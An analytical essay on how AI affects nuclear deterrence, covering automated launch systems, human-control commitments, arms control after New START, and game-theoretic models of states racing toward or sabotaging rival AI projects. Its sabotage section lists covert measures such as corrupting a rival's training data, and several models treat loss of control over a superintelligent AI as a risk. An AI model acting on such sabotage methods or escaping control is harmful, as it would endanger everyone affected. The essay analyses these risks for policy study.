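Launch on warning is more dependable against ICBMs than against missiles from submarines near the coast, which may arrive before leaders can assess a warning and order a response.

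On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a computer error and didn't report an attack to his superiors. He was right, and because real attacks are so much rarer than false alarms, there was good statistical reason to be suspicious. The percentages in the table are illustrative and based on the assumption that the system would detect any real attack.

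| Situation | Chance of a real attack in a year | Chance of a convincing false alarm | Chance that a given warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Peacetime, with nine in ten false alarms removed | 0.1% | 0.5% | 17% |
| Severe crisis | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| Severe crisis, with nine in ten false alarms removed | 10% | 0.5% | 95% |

AI might help to remove false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to discard false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that from earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor. Fewer false alarms would be a real gain, but as the table shows, those that remained would be more believable, and an officer in Petrov's position would have less reason to doubt them.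 Agahi adds that software may detect a launch correctly without understanding the political situation well enough to tell whether the launch is a threat.

### Delegating the decision

States can help protect their ability to retaliate, at almost no financial cost, by authorising commanders in advance to fire if the country's leaders are killed. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances.

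The risk grows with the number of people who can launch. Suppose each of 20 commanders has a one in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake or without good reason. The chance that at least one does so is about 2 per cent a year and 18 per cent over ten years. A state can reduce the risk by requiring two officers to agree, or by delegating only during a crisis, though mistakes are most likely then.

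China told a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026 that its command is highly centralised and that its base commanders need a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, before they launch. This arrangement protects against a rogue commander but makes retaliation more dependent on leaders and communications surviving an attack.

### Automated retaliation

A state could let a machine decide whether to retaliate. The Soviet system Perimeter came close to this, though a person would still have carried out the launch. American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own automated system because faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time to respond.

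Automation might also be useful for making threats. Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, a leader who has handed the launch decision to a computer can't back down out of fear.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people would react this way in *Out of the Loop*. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In one version, President Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In another, he explicitly threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so, and either keeps the decision himself or gives it to an AI system connected to Russia's early-warning sensors. Participants then estimated the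 chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should fight anyway.

Explicit threats worked better than vague ones. In the first study, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The next table compares automated threats with explicit threats that left Putin in control.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
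|---|---|---|---|
| More believable? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| More willing to back down? | Yes | No statistically significant difference | Yes, by 0.18 on a seven-point scale |
| Accident seems more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

The second study used milder wording that left out a line saying a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The members of parliament also saw this version. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent with or without automation, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to a machine.

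*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) argues that this could tempt a state such as Russia to automate launches for offensive purposes. Its summary, that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, overstates the results, since neither the second public sample nor the members of parliament clearly showed both effects. The experiment also made the threat unusually convincing by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would find it hard to prove that its system had no hidden off switch.

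The evidence is enough to take the temptation to automate seriously, but it is less relevant to deterring a first strike. A state that has just lost its cities or its government already has a believable reason to retaliate. Automating the response would therefore add less credibility than it would to a threat over Estonia, and the danger of an accident would remain. In the experiment, Russia's AI would fire when its sensors detected a missile launch or strike aircraft, so a false detection would lead directly to a nuclear attack.

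The data might be biased as well as wrong. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly information that supported their fears, and this contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

### Keeping people in control

Britain, China, France and the United States have made political commitments to limit automation in nuclear command, but Russia has not. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association called for the major nuclear states to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also suggested automated "firebreaks", blocks in command software to stop an AI system from taking steps towards nuclear use. A group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts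 made a similar appeal from Rome in July.

Requiring human control rules out the most dangerous kind of automation, but it doesn't give people time to think. An officer who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is in control only in a narrow sense. The Arms Control Association's other proposal, to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, would do more to provide that time. But a state with vulnerable silos would find it harder to accept, unless it has enough submarines or mobile launchers to retaliate later.

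### How protection can look like preparation

A rival can't tell from satellite images why a silo was built. Most of China's new silos are probably for single-warhead missiles, which would eventually bring its ICBM force to about 600 warheads. Single-warhead missiles are poor first-strike weapons, because an attacker would need about two of them to destroy one American missile in its silo. But China also has a larger missile, the DF-41, which can carry perhaps three warheads. If it put DF-41s in all 320 silos, they would carry 960 warheads, enough to aim two at each of the 400 American silo-based missiles with 160 left over. American planners can't see which missiles are in the silos, so they have to consider both possibilities.

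Early-warning satellites and dispersed launchers are ambiguous because a state would also want both before starting a nuclear war. China's 300 launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile, are a particular problem because the missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The United States could think China was preparing a nuclear strike when it was preparing a conventional one, or could destroy nuclear missiles while trying to hit conventional ones.

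An adversary's reaction can undo some of this protection. Because US policy is to aim only at military targets, each new Chinese silo becomes another target, and assigning two warheads to each of the 320 silos would take 640 more warheads. Lieber and Press expected that emerging Chinese parity would lead Washington to add one to two thousand warheads from its reserves, and that China and Russia would feel pressure to respond. To avoid this, they propose threatening cities in the most extreme cases, which would mean openly threatening to kill civilians. They estimate that a threat to retaliate with 100 warheads might need a force of only 1,000, far smaller than one that must destroy hundreds of hardened military sites after being attacked.

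Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that widening gaps in perception have shaped the Chinese-American nuclear relationship more than deliberate design has. Still, a safer force can also reassure the state that owns it. Kristensen and colleagues point out that Chinese leaders may be less likely to overreact in a crisis if they worry less about losing their weapons. That benefit is greatest for submarines and mobile launchers that can wait to launch, and smallest for silos that depend on launching within minutes.

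### What states could negotiate

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, expects in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that sensors and AI could expose the retaliatory forces of all five main nuclear powers at about the same time, 20 to 25 years after she wrote. She thinks this shared vulnerability might even be stable, because any new weapon would be exposed as soon as a state deployed it. That seems too hopeful, because if each side could disarm the other, both would have a strong reason to fire first, and Kent and Thaler's index of stability would fall towards zero. Gottemoeller accepts that the weapons would face "use-or-lose" pressure.

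She proposes military responses, including decoys and defences, and three kinds of agreement. States could declare each other's second-strike forces a sanctuary and promise not to target them. They could make their forces more predictable by exchanging information and improving secure links between leaders. They could also limit the technologies and weapons that threaten their ability to retaliate, although she admits that the history of controlling technology is not encouraging.

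A promise not to threaten a rival's forces inside an agreed sanctuary is easier to make and break than other commitments. In 1994 Russia and the United States agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but crews could restore the targets within minutes, and neither side could check whether the other had complied. Limits on physical equipment are more useful because they are easier to verify and take longer to reverse.

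| Possible limit | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Silos, launchers and submarines | Numbers, by satellite | Warheads on each missile, without inspections |
| Missile interceptors | Silos on land and objects in orbit | What some satellites are for, and how good the software is |
| Attack submarines near SSBN patrol areas | Intruders that pass coastal sensors | Quiet submarines that the sensors miss |
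| AI that finds launchers | Almost nothing | The software and its data |
| Human control over launch | Written procedures and demonstrations | Whether software could bypass them |

States can verify how many mobile missile launchers a rival has without learning where they will hide. Under START I, signed in 1991, either side could ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open so that satellites could count them. The launchers could then disperse again. Better sensors make this harder, because a satellite network that can verify a treaty continuously might also be able to target the launchers.

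A ban on trailing ballistic missile submarines would suit China and Russia, whose submarines patrol near home, where they can place sensors. American submarines are spread over the open ocean, where nobody could monitor a ban. The US Navy would also lose access to waters where it expects to fight conventional submarines and warships. The United States would probably object to a limit on interceptors in orbit for the same reason it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. That treaty, signed in 1972, limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the United States wanted protection against smaller nuclear states.

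These examples show why a leading state might refuse. It would give up an advantage it has or expects to have, while its rival would give up nothing and have less to fear. It might still agree if it expected to lose its lead soon, or if its rival offered something in return, such as a limit on new silos.

### After New START

New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to avoid anything drastic for six months. When the six months ended, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the two countries were holding no talks and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals.

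According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. Schwartz and Horowitz put most of the blame for its end on Russia, which had suspended inspections in 2023.

At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The same three states, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear issues since 2010, and it has produced no limits.

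The Arms Control Association proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could verify much of the freeze on force size, but checking that no warheads had been added would require inspections. A freeze would hold China's stockpile at about a sixth of the American one and leave the United States free to improve the interceptors, sensors and software that China fears. It would also prevent the United States from adding warheads from its reserves, its quickest way to respond to China's new silos.

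## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it yields a disarming capability

A state that expects a rival's AI to produce weapons that could disarm it in a few years could attack the AI programme now, while its own nuclear deterrent still works. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor followed the same preventive reasoning.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a proposal for keeping the peace on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give one state a "strategic monopoly", for example by exposing submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence work. They also think the state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project rather than accept either outcome, and call the resulting standoff mutual assured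 AI malfunction (MAIM).

The argument has three premises.

1. States can see how close a rival is to superintelligence.
2. They can sabotage its project before it succeeds.
3. A state that expects sabotage will not try to race ahead.

### Seeing a rival's progress

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI companies is easy, because one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most of them. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat.

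But seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what the AI inside it can do. Pruet and colleagues warn that a scientific advance made in a small data centre may be essentially invisible from outside. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a response to critics, argues that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a state still can't reliably punish progress it can't see. The paper's better answer is that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model, so that neither side learned the other's secrets. The paper doesn't claim that such inspectors are ready.

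States also need to know what would justify an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against the standard conditions for deterrence and finds that it falls short.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis objects that this stage could last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that vague threats can work too, since American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is sudden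 and public, whereas a company can automate its research gradually and in secret, so its rivals might disagree for months about whether it had crossed the line.

### Sabotaging the project

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats to other things the rival values. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

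They also doubt that a state could protect its project. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and saboteurs could interfere during construction. Mazarr disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

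Both could be right about different targets. A project that depends on one enormous data centre is vulnerable, but a national AI industry spread over hundreds of sites is not. The feasibility of sabotage therefore depends on whether the decisive work needs one giant facility, and that could change as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

Covert sabotage is the easiest kind to carry out, partly because training runs often go wrong anyway. The same fact makes it a weaker threat, because engineers who blame a failed run on a bug will fix the bug and try again.

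### Whether the threat would deter

The Cold War threat of nuclear retaliation worked by making an attack far worse for the attacker than holding back. The threat of sabotage may not give a state the same reason to stop its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys.

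Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100, would lose 10 if its attempt failed, and has rivals with an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected value of racing is then 0.2 × 100 - 0.8 × 10, or 12, and the value of giving up is 0, so the state races. To deter it, the rivals would need a better than 91 per cent chance of stopping it. If they could raise the loss from a failed attempt to 50 by threatening other things the state values, an 80 per cent chance would be more than enough. But such threats are at the top of the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

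Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping the race. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows it down, and it may avoid the methods its rivals find most alarming. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but it's a much weaker claim than saying a stable standoff already exists.

Mazarr worries most about escalation. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near paranoia. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to agree on the steps of the escalation ladder beforehand, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for total dominance is the real act of aggression, and that sabotage in response is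 self-defence.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. A state that bombed American or Chinese data centres would be attacking a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. That country might not do so, just as Russia didn't after Ukraine destroyed some of its strategic bombers in 2025, but few leaders would want to take that risk.

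### Gradual and abrupt gains

A state's incentive to attack a rival's AI programme depends on how suddenly AI's benefits arrive. Pruet and colleagues imagine two states, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or agree to maintain rough parity, and the laggard can attack the leader's AI or wait. If the benefits arrive gradually, the laggard would suffer from a war but could tolerate the consequences of waiting. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could harm the laggard more than a war would.

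Pruet and colleagues make this argument in words. In a simple formal version, the laggard attacks if

chance the project succeeds × loss if it does × chance that an attack prevents it > expected cost of the resulting war

Suppose, for illustration, that the laggard would lose 100 units of value in a nuclear war and that an attack has a 10 per cent chance of causing one. The expected loss is then 10 units.

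| Situation | Chance the project succeeds | Loss if it does | Chance an attack prevents it | Expected loss avoided | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains | 90% | 10 | 50% | 4.5 | No |
| Abrupt gains | 90% | 80 | 50% | 36 | Yes |
| Abrupt gains, but success looks doubtful | 20% | 80 | 50% | 8 | No |
| Abrupt gains, but the project is well protected | 90% | 80 | 10% | 7.2 | No |

A strong incentive to attack requires abrupt gains, but the laggard must also believe that the rival's project will succeed and that an attack would work. The incentive also depends on the assumption that the laggard is permanently behind. If it could catch up within a year, its loss would be temporary and the second row would look more like the first.

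Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with many discoveries taking years to become usable products. He wrote in early 2026 that most reports showed Chinese experts held similar views. But a gradual lead can still grow large, and the lagging state may fear its eventual size even if no single step justifies an attack. Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas. A leap in software that finds missile launchers could threaten a deterrent even if AI progressed only modestly elsewhere.

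### A race in which disaster doesn't deter

Tan's model asks why two states would race to deploy AGI if both knew it might destroy them. Let p be the chance that the state that deploys first keeps control of its AI, V the prize if it does, D the damage to each state if it doesn't, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything,

value of going first = pV - (1-p)D - I

value of going second = -(1-p)D

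The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out. Going first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however great the damage.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where p is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. A state that doesn't strike avoids the war, so waiting is worth zero and the damage no longer cancels out. It should attack only if pV exceeds I + (1-p)D. The table shows how large the prize must be before a state acts when p is 80 per cent and I is 4. The last column changes one of Tan's assumptions.

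| Damage from failure (D) | Nuclear first strike | AI race, rival certain to deploy | AI race, rival has an even chance of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 1,000 | 255 | 5 | 130 |

When D is 100 and the rival is certain to deploy, any prize between 5 and 30 leads a state to deploy even though it expects to lose overall. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

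The result depends on the state believing that its rival will deploy anyway. If the rival might hold back, deploying creates a danger that might otherwise never arise, and fear of disaster restrains the state again. Mistrust can also make things worse than in the basic model. If D were 100, a state that thought it had an 80 per cent chance of keeping control and its rival only 70 per cent would deploy first even if there were no prize, because it would think it was making the world safer.

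Sharing the prize also restores restraint. With D at 100, guaranteeing the loser about 45 per cent of the gains would eliminate the suicide region, and an equal split would remove any reason to go first. Tan suggests a treaty to share the gains, but a winner with overwhelming power could refuse to share them. His other remedy is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to eliminate the suicide region completely, and nobody could afford that if the disaster were global ruin.

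In Tan's model, the lagging state can race or lose, but it can't attack its rival's programme. Tan also assumes that losing the race means losing everything. A state whose nuclear weapons still deterred the winner would keep much of what it had, which would have much the same effect as receiving a share of the prize.

### When sabotage gives way to cooperation

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma over sabotage. Together they would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. With illustrative payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each.

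Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. It would make sense if an advantage won in one round carried over into the next.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. In the illustrative game, suppose any sabotage lowers both sides' payoffs by 2 because it makes an AI disaster more likely. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is then stable, but so is mutual sabotage, since a state that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too.

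Shared danger can therefore encourage cooperation in Root's game but restrain no one in Tan's, because states in the two games have different beliefs about what their own choices can change. The danger is a reason for restraint if restraint makes disaster less likely, but not if the rival will cause the same danger anyway. Tan notes that cooperation is also stable in a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. He says that model covers the time before a race begins, whereas his covers a race already under way.

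### Making AI infrastructure survivable

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, draws a different lesson from the Cold War. It proposes that the United States make its own AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, as second-strike forces are, instead of threatening a rival's AI programme. The United States would also develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

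Mazarr similarly proposes that rivals hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure and promise not to attack each other's. He argues that MAIM gets nuclear deterrence backwards. In his view, the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, not because each constantly threatened one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, but don't think it has to meet the same conditions as nuclear deterrence.

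| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | An attack | A project that might succeed |
| What has to survive or stay exposed | The defender's weapons must survive | The rival's project must stay exposed |
| What the target stands to lose | Its cities | Its project, perhaps only for a few months |
| What better protection does | Makes a first strike less attractive | Makes sabotage less attractive, but also protects a bid for dominance |

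The two kinds of attack are most alike in the fear that drives them. A state that expects to become vulnerable has a reason to act early, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to hurry.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence fails most clearly over protection. A hardened silo protects a missile its owner could use to retaliate, but a hardened data centre might help its owner build the means to disarm a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare hardened data centres to the missile defences that the superpowers agreed to limit in 1972, and want states to promise not to build such data centres. If AI's gains are gradual, RAND's approach is safer, because the laggard can tolerate the leader's progress and protection makes an attack futile. If the gains are abrupt, a laggard that saw its rival moving data centres underground might attack before the work was finished.

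*Analytical Evaluation Report (2026)*, an anonymous blog review of the Rideout strategy, objects that China could read the hardening of American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. The review also expresses doubt that a state could ride out AI that improved itself faster than people could respond.

A laggard can avoid some of these problems by countering the weapons themselves, which does not require attacking its rival's data centres. If better decoys and quieter submarines cut the laggard's loss in the abrupt case from 80 to 20, the expected loss that an attack would avoid falls from 36 to 9, less than the expected loss from the war.
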